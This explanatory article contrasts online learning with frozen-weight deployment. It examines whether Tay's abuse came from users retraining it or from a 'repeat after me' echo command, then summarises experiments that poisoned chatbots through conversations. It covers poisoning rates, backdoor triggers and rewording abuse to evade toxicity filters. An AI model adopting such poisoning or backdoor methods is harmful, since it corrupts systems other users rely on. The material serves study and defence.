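# Microsoft Tay and the difference between online learning and frozen-weight deployment

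## What separates a model that keeps learning from one with frozen weights?

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down within 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, 2017). Tay became the standard example of an AI system that users corrupted by teaching it, so writers usually use it to introduce the distinction between systems that keep learning while people use them and systems that stop learning before release.

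Most language models in public use today do not keep learning, at least between releases. They still misbehave, and some misbehave more as the months go by.

### Weights, training and use

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time (a token is usually a piece of a word). What it produces for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers inside it, of which a large model has billions. Nobody sets these by hand. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token in some existing text, a program measures how far those probabilities were from the token that really came next, and every weight then moves a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. One such move looks like this:

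$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Here θ is the list of weights. The gradient, g, is a list of the same length, and each entry gives how steeply the error rises when that weight increases. The minus sign means each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error. The step size η, or learning rate, scales how far it moves. If a weight is 2.0, its gradient entry is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

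*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a review of the underlying mathematics, divides training into two stages. Pretraining on trillions of tokens teaches the model to use language. Alignment training then adjusts the weights, often using people's judgements of sample replies, to make the model helpful and safe. During training, developers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and can test, release or restore any of them.

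Using the model, unlike training it, involves no gradient computation and leaves the weights θ unchanged. The model takes as input its context, which is all the text available to it before it replies, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents fetched by a search and any notes stored from earlier sessions. Krishnamurthy puts the typical limit on context at about 100,000 tokens. From the context and the weights, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

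### When the weights change

The rule that updates a model's weights during training works just as well after release, and operators decide when to stop applying it. They usually choose online learning, periodic retraining or frozen weights.

In online learning, a model keeps updating while in use, after each message or small batch of messages. The name has nothing to do with the internet. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a program that predicts tomorrow's stock price, finds out at the end of the day how wrong it was, adjusts itself and predicts again. The idea is old. In *Parallel Online Learning*, Hsu, Karampatziakis and colleagues (2011) take as their model case the perceptron of 1958, a simple classifier that added or subtracted the features of each example it got wrong. They also note that neural-network researchers say "stochastic gradient descent"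 and learning theorists say "online gradient descent" for what is basically the same procedure. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) notes that a rule which updates on one training example at a time can also be used for online learning. The mathematics can therefore be the same in the laboratory and in public use. The differences are who supplies the examples and whether anybody tests the result before the public uses it.

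How easily new messages can change a model that keeps learning depends heavily on the step size. Hsu and colleagues describe 1/√t as a common schedule, where t is the number of examples so far. On this schedule, the ten-thousandth message moves the weights a hundredth as far as the first message would have with the same gradient. The model therefore becomes harder to change over time, whereas with a constant step size it stays as easy to change as it was at the start.

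An update prompted by one conversation can also affect other users' conversations, because users of a chatbot normally share one set of weights. A network spreads what it has learned across many of those weights. Krishnamurthy explains that a single update to fit new data therefore tends to change the model's behaviour on old subjects too, sometimes badly enough to erase earlier abilities.

In periodic retraining, the operator collects data for hours, weeks or months, trains on it out of public view, and then releases new weights. Krishnamurthy gives "weeks to months" as the usual cycle for deployed language models. One example is the chatbot Meta released in 2022, which Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *BlenderBot 3*. The paper's subtitle describes an agent that "continually" learns, but according to a footnote, training happens in successive large batches and "the model is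 not updated online". BlenderBot 3 was online in the everyday sense, since it could search the internet during a conversation, but its weights did not change as it talked. The pause between collecting and releasing lets the developer filter the data and test the new checkpoint, though deliberately planted bad examples (data poisoning) may still get through.

Frozen weights stay the same for as long as a released version is in use. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat door whose makers train a detector on photographs of cats and dogs, install it in a customer's home and never update it. Commercial language models work in much the same way, except that developers usually release a replacement within months. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises developers that the weights behind a given Claude model name never change and that an updated version gets a new name.

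Some model names come with no promise of fixed weights. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists "chat-latest", which points to whatever model currently serves ChatGPT's paying users. The company moved it to a new snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, so someone who tested "chat-latest" in September and again in December would have tested different models. That alone would not be evidence of learning from users, because a developer can produce new weights without training on users' messages.

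Operators freeze weights largely for the sake of testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a way for released models to update themselves, but describes the main drawback as "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one particular set of weights, so after an update they describe a model that is no longer running. Miller and colleagues draw a similar line for software in general. In their account, ordinary code is fixed at release and somebody on the team understands it well enough to trace an error to its source, but the team loses that understanding when software changes itself while running. This overstates the benefit of freezing a neural network, since nobody can explain a bad reply by reading billions of frozen weights either, but freezing does let the developer repeat a test on the same model.

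### The harm rate, and two ways for it to move

Let H(t) be the share of a system's replies at time t that are harmful, by whatever standard the operator applies. Then

$$H(t) = \sum_x D_t(x)\, h(x;\theta_t)$$

where x runs over all possible inputs, each one a whole context. D_t(x) is the share of the traffic at time t that consists of x, and h(x; θ_t) is the chance that the weights in use at that time produce a harmful reply to x. The result is an average, weighted by how often people send each thing. Krishnamurthy defines a model's rate of made-up facts in the same form. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use h under the name "elicitation probability", and one way they estimate it is to sample many replies to a single query and count.

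In a hypothetical example, a model receives ordinary messages and one jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

| | Jailbreak's share of traffic | Chance of harm, ordinary message | Chance of harm, jailbreak | Harmful replies per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 0.01% | 50% | 600 |
| The jailbreak spreads | 1% | 0.01% | 50% | 5,100 |
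| The weights change | 0.1% | 0.46% | 50% | 5,100 |
| Both happen | 1% | 0.46% | 50% | 9,550 |

Drift is any change over time in how a deployed system is observed to behave. When the jailbreak spreads, the drift is input-driven because the traffic, D, has changed while the weights, θ, have stayed the same. Drift is update-driven if the weights change under the same traffic. Harmful replies rise to 5,100 per million in either case, so a person who watches only the total cannot tell which has happened.

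If both move between time 1 and time 2, the difference splits exactly:

$$H(2)-H(1)=\sum_x [D_2(x)-D_1(x)]\,h(x;\theta_1)+\sum_x D_2(x)\,[h(x;\theta_2)-h(x;\theta_1)]$$

The sum to the left of the plus sign is the part due to inputs, and the sum to the right is the part due to weights. In the table's last row, inputs account for about 4,500 extra harmful replies per million and weights for about 4,450, though the split shifts slightly if one counts the weights first. Freezing the weights removes only the part due to weights.

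The two parts are also linked under online learning, because the messages a model receives now help determine its later weights. A crowd that sends hostile messages immediately raises D for those messages. If the system trains on them, h may rise too, including for people who never sent one.

Freezing the weights makes the model's contribution stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The same context produces the same probabilities in November as in March. The stream of replies can still change, because it depends on what people send. For this reason, Jones and colleagues represent test traffic and real traffic as two separate distributions. They add that a developer can narrow the gap with data from a small public trial, but that such a trial does not address changes over time.

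A high volume of queries can also make a model appear to drift. Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues observe, while deployed models answer billions a day. Suppose every query had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries would produce at least one harmful reply about 0.1% of the time, and a million queries from the public would do so 63% of the time, even with H constant. A first scandal in a system's third month is therefore weak evidence that anything about the system has changed.

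Anthropic warns that the systems around its models' fixed weights, including safety classifiers and the code that samples replies, can change and occasionally shift behaviour a little. Strictly speaking, h also depends on these systems, which the formula leaves out, and a change in them is neither update-driven nor input-driven.

### Sampling, conversation and "concept drift"

A model with frozen weights can give different answers to the same prompt because it draws each token at random. In a toy example from Krishnamurthy, the text so far is "The dog chased" and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". Out of a thousand attempts with the same weights and prompt, about a hundred would continue with "car". A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these odds. At half the normal temperature, the probability of "cat" rises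 to about 0.86, and as the temperature approaches zero the model always picks the likeliest word. Users cannot always change this setting; OpenAI, for example, does not let them choose a temperature for GPT-6 Astra. Refusals are subject to the same randomness, so a model that refuses a request one day and grants it the next may not have changed. Jones and colleagues found that jailbreaks that seem to fail do produce harmful replies at some low rate if sampled often enough.

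A model can also pick up something new during a conversation without any change to its weights. If it is shown that 2 goes to 4, 3 to 9 and 5 to 25, and is then asked about 7, it answers 49. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the "learning" happens entirely in the text the model is reading. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats in-context learning and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) as two channels for the same information. In-context learning computes a temporary memory from the data and leaves the original weights unchanged, while fine-tuning writes the data into the weights, so the model then answers without the data in its context. In practice, this means a new conversation starts without the squares learned in context, unless an outside store puts them back. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes such a system, which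 keeps written lessons for a model whose weights never change.

The word "drift" can be confusing here because machine-learning researchers already use "concept drift" for something else. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines it as change over time in the statistical properties of the target domain, and *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) as an unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data. Both definitions describe changes outside the model. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes "virtual" drift, a change in the inputs that D describes, from "real" drift, a change in the right answer to a given input. For example, if a frozen model is asked who governs a country before and after an election that changes the government, it will probably give the same answer both times, and the second will be wrong. Neither D nor θ has changed, and the model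 cannot reflect the election result until someone retrains it or puts the news into its context.

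## What happened to Tay, and did users really retrain it?

Microsoft promoted Tay as a chatbot that got better by talking to people, and most accounts of its failure assume that it learned its racism from them. But the company declined at the time to explain how Tay worked, and two people who went through its tweets that week concluded that the worst ones involved no learning.

### From XiaoIce to Zo

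When Microsoft launched Tay, it already had a popular chatbot, XiaoIce, which it had released in China in 2014. Santa Clara University cites a New York Times report that millions of young people there talked to XiaoIce every day, often after a break-up or the loss of a job. Fortune (2016) put its audience at 15 million on the day Tay launched, while WGBH (2016) attributes a figure of 40 million to Microsoft. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, later said Microsoft had hoped Tay would repeat this success, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016).

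Tay went live on Wednesday 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and had it write like a teenager. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet gave it a crash* (2016) puts the first tweet at 1:14 p.m. in Lagos (8:14 a.m. in New York). Microsoft promised on its website, quoted by Snopes (2016), that Tay would get "smarter" the more people chatted with it, so the experience could be "more personalized for you". The company also said that Tay's main source was anonymised public data and that staff, including improvisational comedians, had written material for it. Tay therefore had a lot of other people's language to draw on before anyone on Twitter spoke to it.

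Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people, soon took an interest in Tay. In a 2016 post on the blog Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed what they did. The first thread about Tay opened at 11:00, and for nearly six hours its readers goaded the bot more or less at random. This amused them but, in Thomas's view, had no lasting effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would copy a message if told "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan with a working example. Thomas gives no time zone. If the times are Eastern, the discovery came about eight and a half hours after Tay's first tweet, leaving a little over seven hours to exploit it. If they are Pacific, it came three hours later than that.

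By evening Tay had praised Hitler and agreed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were probably an inside job. Just after midnight in New York it tweeted that humans needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours in public. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. That is roughly 100 a minute, too many for staff to have read each one before it appeared. In the morning Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets.

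Microsoft gave the press two explanations that point to different faults. In one, which Snopes and The Verge quote, the company wrote that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and that these reflected how some people were talking to it. In the other, which WGBH quotes, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The first suggests that Tay learned the inappropriate responses from its users, but the second need not involve learning, since people can abuse a commenting feature without teaching the bot anything.

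Lee apologised on Friday 25 March in a Microsoft blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay came back five days later. Fortune (2016) describes it tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, partly in reply to itself, until it swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate on launch day. Thomas's blog speculated that somebody had hacked the account, but Microsoft said it had switched Tay on by mistake. The account was private by 31 March.

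Tay's second appearance is weak evidence of whether the racism had stuck. Fortune noticed no racist tweets this time, only one about smoking drugs in front of the police. But Microsoft had been working on Tay all week and could easily have restored an older version or tightened its filters. Tay also got caught in a loop, which left few other replies to judge by.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, conceded that Tay "was not up to these marks", meaning the company's standards for trustworthy and respectful bots, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December 2016. The Hustle's *Why, though?* cites a complaint by the news site Quartz that Zo overcorrected and refused to discuss anything remotely political. Avoiding whole topics makes a bot harder to provoke whether or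 not it learns from users, so this restriction does not show which fault Microsoft thought it was fixing.

### Did Tay keep what users told it?

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gives the most detailed version of the claim that Tay learned from users in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and attackers skewed that data towards abuse by bombarding the bot with racist language and using "repeat after me". Tay's algorithms then learned to generate similar material, which the bot repeated "unpromptedly" to innocent users. If that is right, the attack made harmful replies more likely for everyone, including users who took no part in it.

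The press gave much the same account. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes Tay absorbing hate speech until it produced hate speech on its own. The Washington Times (2016) reports that Tay first replied with what others had told it and then learned to espouse racism. MIT Technology Review attributes Tay's behavior to a training set of nasty tweets. The blog Ftrain instead describes Tay copying bits of what people wrote into a database of stock phrases, rearranging them and later parroting them to other people. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* also assumes that Tay built other users' statements into its replies. A phrase database could have spread abuse from one user to another without any change to the weights.

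None of these accounts shows Tay taking a message from one user and later reusing it, without being told to, in a reply to someone else. MITRE's evidence is also hard to trace. A copy of the catalogue's forerunner on the site Hack Liberty cites only Lee's apology as its source on Tay, and Lee did not describe how Tay was trained. MITRE's staff may have known more than they cited. The Guardian's report, which Thomas quotes, is more open about its reasoning. It said that Tay was mostly just repeating other users, but that "the nature of AI means that it learns from those interactions". The Guardian was inferring that Tay learned from users because AI systems in general were supposed to.

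Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, argues in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that Tay had a back door and that nobody taught it anything. A user told Tay to repeat after them, and Tay replied that it would do its best. The user then sent something offensive, Tay posted it back, and the user took a screenshot of only that last message, so the words looked like Tay's own. Ottenheimer compares this to recording your own voice, playing it back and declaring the tape recorder alive. He reports having analysed tens of thousands of tweets and says the cause was "almost always dictation".

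Both sides agree that users exploited the command. They disagree about what happened to the text after Tay posted it. MITRE says it entered the training data, while Ottenheimer thinks it did not. Thomas took first one position and then the other on the same day. Thomas first wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where the bot could remix it, and that "on-line learning" then reinforced it. At 5:25 p.m. Pacific time, Thomas added a note that this now looked wrong, because a search had found no case of Tay later reusing dictated text. By 7:00 p.m., Thomas had added an example of an offensive reply from Tay, about the comedian Ricky Gervais, that nobody had dictated.

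Searching for a few hours without finding anything is weak evidence, especially when most of the material is gone. Gizmodo reported that Microsoft had deleted virtually all the tweets and that some surviving screenshots might be doctored. Thomas relied on 4chan threads and cached or captured tweets, and admitted in the post to extrapolating from this evidence without access to Tay's code, test results or procedures.

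Thomas has a stronger argument that a programmer wrote the "repeat after me" command by hand. A system that learns to chat from examples would not naturally follow an instruction to copy the next message exactly, and Tay had other functions that worked on command. On launch day, The Next Web (2016) listed jokes, stories, games and horoscopes among them. Thomas suspected that the command was left over from early development, when only engineers talked to the bot, and blamed Microsoft's quality control for not removing it. But BuzzFeed News calls it a game, which would make it a deliberate feature. In either case, Tay could have followed the command without learning anything from its users.

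A reader of the blog then commented that late-1990s chatroom bots written in AIML, a language for chatbot rules, had the same feature. Thomas found a "repeat after me" rule for ALICE, an older AIML chatbot. In a follow-up post, which Ottenheimer quotes, Thomas claimed that Tay used ALICE's open-source library or something similar. The match is suggestive, but an echo game is an obvious chatbot feature, and two teams could easily have thought of it separately. Ottenheimer goes much too far in calling the result "scientific proof that AI was not compromised". Ottenheimer also claims that The Verge reached the same conclusion, but The Verge had reported that some of the stranger tweets were unprompted.

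A comment under Thomas's post goes further. The commenter claims to have worked on Tay in its fairly early stages at Microsoft Research and to have left because of the direction the project took. They say Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. This account is unverified, and when Thomas asked whether Tay used ALICE, no answer appeared. Even if true, it would not rule out influence from users. The commenter compares Tay's tweets to the results of a "googlebomb", in which people plant links to push an offensive page up the search rankings. Googlebombs work only because a search engine keeps taking in new material from the public.

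### What "smarter" could have meant

Microsoft's slogan is the main reason to think that Tay learned from users, but it is vague. BuzzFeed News quotes Microsoft researcher Kati London as saying before the launch that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets". Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, quotes more of the sentence, which continues "in terms of how she can speak to you". In the longer version, London seems to be describing a bot that adapts to each person.

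Other launch-day reports fit that reading. According to Fortune, Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. CIO's *Microsoft's Millennial Twitter chatbot is both totes cringey and epically awesome* reports that it looked for details such as a user's nickname and gender, and The Next Web adds that users could have their data deleted. This sounds more like persistent memory than online learning. A system with persistent memory saves notes outside its weights and consults them in later sessions, so abuse in one user's notes would not normally affect its replies to other users.

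Microsoft may also have been referring to future learning. Ottenheimer quotes a news report in which a spokeswoman said the company would use whatever Tay learned to "inform future products". In a passage of the apology quoted in O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, Lee writes that Microsoft expected through more interaction "to learn more and for the AI to get better and better". Lee's statement is equally compatible with a model that updates after every message and with periodic retraining, which would have left Tay's weights unchanged throughout the day.

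A user's message could therefore have ended up in several places:

| Where the message went | Who could see the effect | Would the weights change that day? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, once Tay had echoed it | Anyone who saw the tweet or a screenshot | No | Many threads that begin with the command |
| Notes about that user | Mainly the same user | No | Launch-day descriptions of tailored replies |
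| A shared database of phrases | Any user | No | Assertions in the press, without a matched pair |
| Logs for training a later version | Users of the later version | No | General remarks by Microsoft |
| The weights, through online learning | Any user | Yes | MITRE's account, without a matched pair |

Tay may have combined several of these. Only the last would make it an example of online learning.

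### Sorting the tweets

Learning during the day would leave a recognisable trace. A user would introduce some phrase or claim on 23 March that was missing from Tay's original material, and Tay would later produce it for a different user who had not dictated it. The best-known tweets look like this:

| What Tay posted | What prompted it | Reported by | Would it need learning that day? |
|---|---|---|---|
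| Abuse copied word for word | "Repeat after me" | BuzzFeed News | No |
| A message over a photograph of Hitler | A user sent in the picture | BuzzFeed News | No |
| Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism" | A question about whether Gervais is an atheist | The Verge | No |
| The Holocaust "was made up" | A question about whether it happened | The Washington Times | No |
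| Caitlyn Jenner is a hero; Jenner "isn't a real woman" | The words "Bruce Jenner", without dictation | The Verge | Probably not |
| It had "heard ppl saying" they wouldn't mind Trump | A pro-Trump message | TechRadar | Possibly |
| "Hitler was right" | Not reported | The Washington Times | Possibly, if nobody dictated it |
| Gamergate "sux" | Questions about Gamergate | The Washington Post | No, if staff wrote the reply |

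BuzzFeed News reported an exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then tried the "repeat after me" command and got the remark. So whatever usually kept Tay off the subject was still working, and the command bypassed it. This is weak evidence against the idea that Tay had absorbed anti-Semitism from its users, because a hand-written filter could have produced the refusal whatever the underlying model had learned. The picture game could be exploited in a similar way. Tay circled a face in any photograph it received and put a message over it, which was harmless until somebody sent a photograph of Hitler.

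Reporters often treated the Gervais reply as proof that Tay had learned something bad, since nobody had dictated it. The Washington Post correctly used it to show that the command could not explain everything. But a tweet that no user dictated may still have come from the public data that Microsoft collected before the launch. Thomas thought the reply looked like an ordinary machine-made sentence drawn from a large body of text, with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism joined in the wrong way. He suggested that if someone had asked Tay about Christianity, it might have replied that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. Nobody would have taken a screenshot of that reply, even though its grammar would have been no better.

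The Holocaust reply is even easier to explain, because "It was made up" could answer almost any question about whether something happened. A bot that matches questions to likely answers could produce it without any view on history. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* uses the exchange as an example of a system that found patterns in public data and comedians' writing but remained "profoundly inhuman" in other respects.

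Tay contradicted itself about Caitlyn Jenner and about feminism, which it called a "cult" and a "cancer" before saying it loved it, all within 15 hours. The Washington Post suggested that users' efforts to steer the bot had confused it. But a model that never changed could produce the same contradictions, because people had argued both sides of these questions online long before Tay's launch, and a bot that copies their language will sometimes repeat one side and sometimes the other. The hostile tweet about Jenner, for example, mentions a woman of the year award she had received in 2015. Users who fed Tay both opinions that day would have had the same effect, so the contradictions don't show whether users retrained it. They are evidence against the idea that Tay moved steadily toward one ideology, and The Verge made a similar point at the time.

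The Trump reply is a better candidate for something Tay learned from users. "Heard ppl saying" could mean that Tay was repeating what other users had told it, as TechRadar concluded. But Donald Trump was running for president that spring, and many people had already posted similar remarks. The wording of "Hitler was right" is much closer to what the trolls were sending, but without the message before it, nobody can tell whether Tay was echoing one of them.

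The clearest change during the day may have come from Microsoft's own staff. Supporters of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign aimed largely at women in the video-game world, spent hours trying to win Tay over. When one of them asked, Tay replied "i think i do". It also answered questions about Gamergate with one of a couple of nearly identical messages condemning it and calling for equal treatment of the sexes. The Washington Post inferred that the team had intervened to correct the bot, while Thomas interpreted the same messages as a fixed rule against trolling. If the Post is right, Tay's behaviour did change in public on 23 March, but a Microsoft employee changed it, in the opposite direction from the retraining usually attributed to users.

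Tay posted so many tweets that it could easily have produced a few offensive ones that users hadn't dictated, even if it never changed. If one undictated reply in a thousand was offensive and all 96,000 tweets were undictated, about 96 would have been offensive, which is more than enough for a day of headlines. Journalists saw the examples that users thought worth sharing, so those examples are very weak evidence of how often Tay went wrong or whether it did so more often later in the day.

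The timing of the abuse is also inconclusive. If ordinary hostile chat was retraining Tay, six hours of it before 16:50 should have had some effect, and Thomas saw none. But this is consistent with MITRE's account, in which the command played a part in the poisoning, because the command only became widely known at 16:55. Tay's replies to uninvolved users after that time would distinguish the two accounts, but nobody has published a sample of them.

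If Tay learned little or nothing, the wave of abuse came largely from a change in what people sent it. Instructions on 4chan prompted that change, and Tay responded as it would have to the same commands that morning. A chatbot can start praising Hitler without new weights, and Grok did so in July 2025 after a change to its instructions.

### What Microsoft disclosed

Lee's apology is the closest thing to an official account, and it deals mainly with testing and blame. Lee says Microsoft built in "a lot of filtering" and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He says the company prepared for many kinds of abuse but made a "critical oversight" for "this specific attack", in which a subset of users exploited a vulnerability. The Washington Post noted that Lee did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. Lee also does not say whether Tay's weights changed after launch or whether the system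 kept text that users had dictated to it.

Lee's wording fits the echo command slightly better. "Vulnerability" would be an odd name for Tay's main feature if Microsoft had designed it to learn from everything people said to it, but an engineer might equally use the word for a missing filter on the training data. Elsewhere in the post, Lee writes that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which suggests learning from users, although he is describing AI systems in general. WGBH reports that Microsoft declined to comment when NPR asked how it had written Tay's algorithm. Nadella did not discuss the mechanism in his remarks about the drawing board.

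Microsoft presented Tay as a system that learned, and it may well have been one. Experiments have since shown that users' messages can corrupt chatbots that train on them. But the public evidence that users changed Tay's weights on 23 March 2016 is thin. It consists of a slogan about getting smarter, a statement that begins "as it learns", and later descriptions that cite no internal records. The evidence for the echo command is much better, because many of the threads showed users typing it. The command is enough to explain a large share of the worst tweets, though not all of them. Miller and colleagues, among others, use Tay as an example of software that changes itself, and they may be right about such software even if Tay turns out to be a poor example.

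Microsoft could probably settle the question with records that any large project would produce. The simplest test would be to compare a copy of the model from the morning of 23 March with one from midnight. If the two files are identical, nobody retrained Tay that day. If they differ, engineers could ask each copy the questions about Gervais and the Holocaust a few thousand times and count the offensive answers. They would also need any database of phrases or user notes, with the time of each entry, since Tay could have repeated abuse stored there without any change to its weights. The edit history of its hand-written rules would show who added the echo command and when the Gamergate replies were added.

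Outsiders could do some of this work if they had the complete message log, with both sides of every conversation and the time of each message. They could search for phrases that passed through Tay from one user to another without anyone dictating them. The tweets alone would not be enough, because the system could also have drawn on private messages and conversations on Kik and GroupMe. A month after the shutdown, Leith (2016) argued in *Leith on life* that Microsoft owed it to the world to put Tay back online.

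Developers have used logs before to find out whether users changed a chatbot's behavior. Thomas quotes a developer whose own chatbot "went casually racist" within a day or two of being switched on. From the logs, the developer traced the bot's new hatred of Asians to one particularly vitriolic user.

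## How do users corrupt a model that trains on their messages?

Since Tay, researchers have deliberately corrupted chatbots by talking to them in experiments where they controlled the training and could measure the bot before and after. The attack that most people believe happened to Tay works in these experiments. However, making a bot abusive towards polite users required a large share of the conversations to be hostile, while some later attacks with narrower aims needed only a few hundred examples.

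### From a message to new weights

The operator logs each conversation. A program then usually removes spam, private details and any abuse it recognises, and the rest is turned into training examples. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studies dialogue-based learning, in which each example pairs the last few turns of a conversation with the human's next message. Training makes the bot more likely to write that message itself. Developers don't use the bot's own replies as the messages to learn, because that would reinforce its mistakes.

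This gives users a lot of power. Suppose the bot forecasts light showers and the user answers with an insult. The insult then becomes a training example of a good reply to a weather forecast. Training on this example makes the bot slightly more likely to insult anyone who asks about the weather.

Imitating users makes sense for a bot that chats as an equal. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) points out that it suits an assistant less well, because people give an assistant instructions and don't want instructions back. Developers of assistants can use ratings instead. A user gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training makes similar replies more or less likely. Attackers have found a way to corrupt models trained this way too, even though users no longer write the text that the model learns to produce.

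### A worked example

Suppose a bot has a single number, p, for its tendency to give a hostile reply, and updates it after every message:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.99\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.01\,y$$

Here y is 1 if the message was hostile and 0 if it was not. The bot keeps 99% of its old tendency and takes 1% from the latest message. If a share s of messages is hostile and p starts at 0, then after n messages p is on average

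$$p_n = s\,(1 - 0.99^n)$$

With 40% hostile messages, p reaches about 0.25 after 100 messages. If the attack went on indefinitely it would level off at 0.40.

Now suppose the attackers leave and the next 100 messages are all clean. Each one multiplies p by 0.99, so p falls only to about 0.09. Over those 100 messages the bot gives about 16 hostile replies on average, all to people who did nothing wrong. p drops below 0.01 only after about 320 clean messages in total.

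A larger step size makes the bot easier to corrupt but also lets it recover faster. If each message counted for 10% instead of 1%, p would be almost exactly 0.40 after the attack and then practically zero after 100 clean messages.

Periodic retraining delays the damage. If the operator saves the same 200 messages, shuffles them and trains on them overnight, p stays at 0 all day and nobody gets a hostile reply. The new checkpoint has a p of about 0.17. If the operator releases it without noticing the change, p stays there until the next release, however polite users are.

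The example leaves out context. A real chatbot can be polite to one person and rude to another, and most of the experimental results depend on this.

### Poisoning two chatbots

Weeks and colleagues attacked two chatbots, both very small by current standards. They built the first, DD-BART, by training a language model with 140 million weights on about 13,000 conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a version of Facebook's original BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, personality and knowledge.

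The researchers used other chatbots to simulate users because they thought using people would be impractical and unethical. For each victim chatbot, they generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations, which gave 120,000 training examples, and trained five copies of the victim on random halves of these. Some of the simulated users were malicious. The attacker controlled only those users' messages and could not alter the training process or stop harmless users from talking to the bot. But the bot learned to imitate the users' side of the conversations.

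In an indiscriminate attack, the malicious users were abusive in every message. The researchers varied the share of conversations they poisoned and counted how often the retrained bot gave a toxic reply. The table gives the result for the most successful of three ways of producing the abuse.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, ordinary message | DD-BART, toxic message | BlenderBot, ordinary message | BlenderBot, toxic message |
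|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 43.2% |

Poisoning 1% of conversations mostly taught the bots to answer abuse with abuse. A polite user would have received one or two toxic replies in a thousand. DD-BART became too toxic for ordinary use only when 30% of conversations were poisoned, and BlenderBot was less affected even then. The researchers suspect that BlenderBot's training in empathy helped, though the two bots also differed in size and design. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the program that counted toxic replies was tuned to avoid false alarms and detected only about two-thirds of the toxic examples in its own test.

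The abuse worked best when it fitted the conversation. With 30% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave ordinary users toxic replies 1.5% of the time when the abuse consisted of random tweets, and 22% of the time when it came from a chatbot that responded to what the model had just said. Automating such responsive abuse took some effort in 2023. The researchers' purpose-built abusive bot at first gave toxic replies only 40% of the time, and they found it easier to prompt a general language model to be rude.

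They also tried a backdoor attack, repeatedly associating a particular word, the trigger, with abuse so that the bot would behave normally until that word appeared in the conversation. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of messages containing the trigger and to only 1.3% of other messages. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 2% of trigger messages when the abuse was varied, even with 30% of conversations poisoned. More repetitive abuse raised that rate to 99.5%, while the rate for other messages was only 0.6%. Repetitive abuse is easier for an operator to spot, so the attacker has to choose between a stronger attack and one that is harder to detect.

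Weeks and colleagues then added defences. One filter removed toxic examples before training. A stricter version also checked the bot's replies before sending them. A third defence kept the toxic examples but labelled them, so that developers could later ask the bot for the clean kind. The researchers tested each against an ordinary attacker and against an adaptive one, who used existing software to reword the abuse until a toxicity classifier no longer recognised it. These are the results for DD-BART with 30% of conversations poisoned:

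| Defence | Ordinary attacker: reply to ordinary / toxic message | Adaptive attacker: reply to ordinary / toxic message |
|---|---|---|
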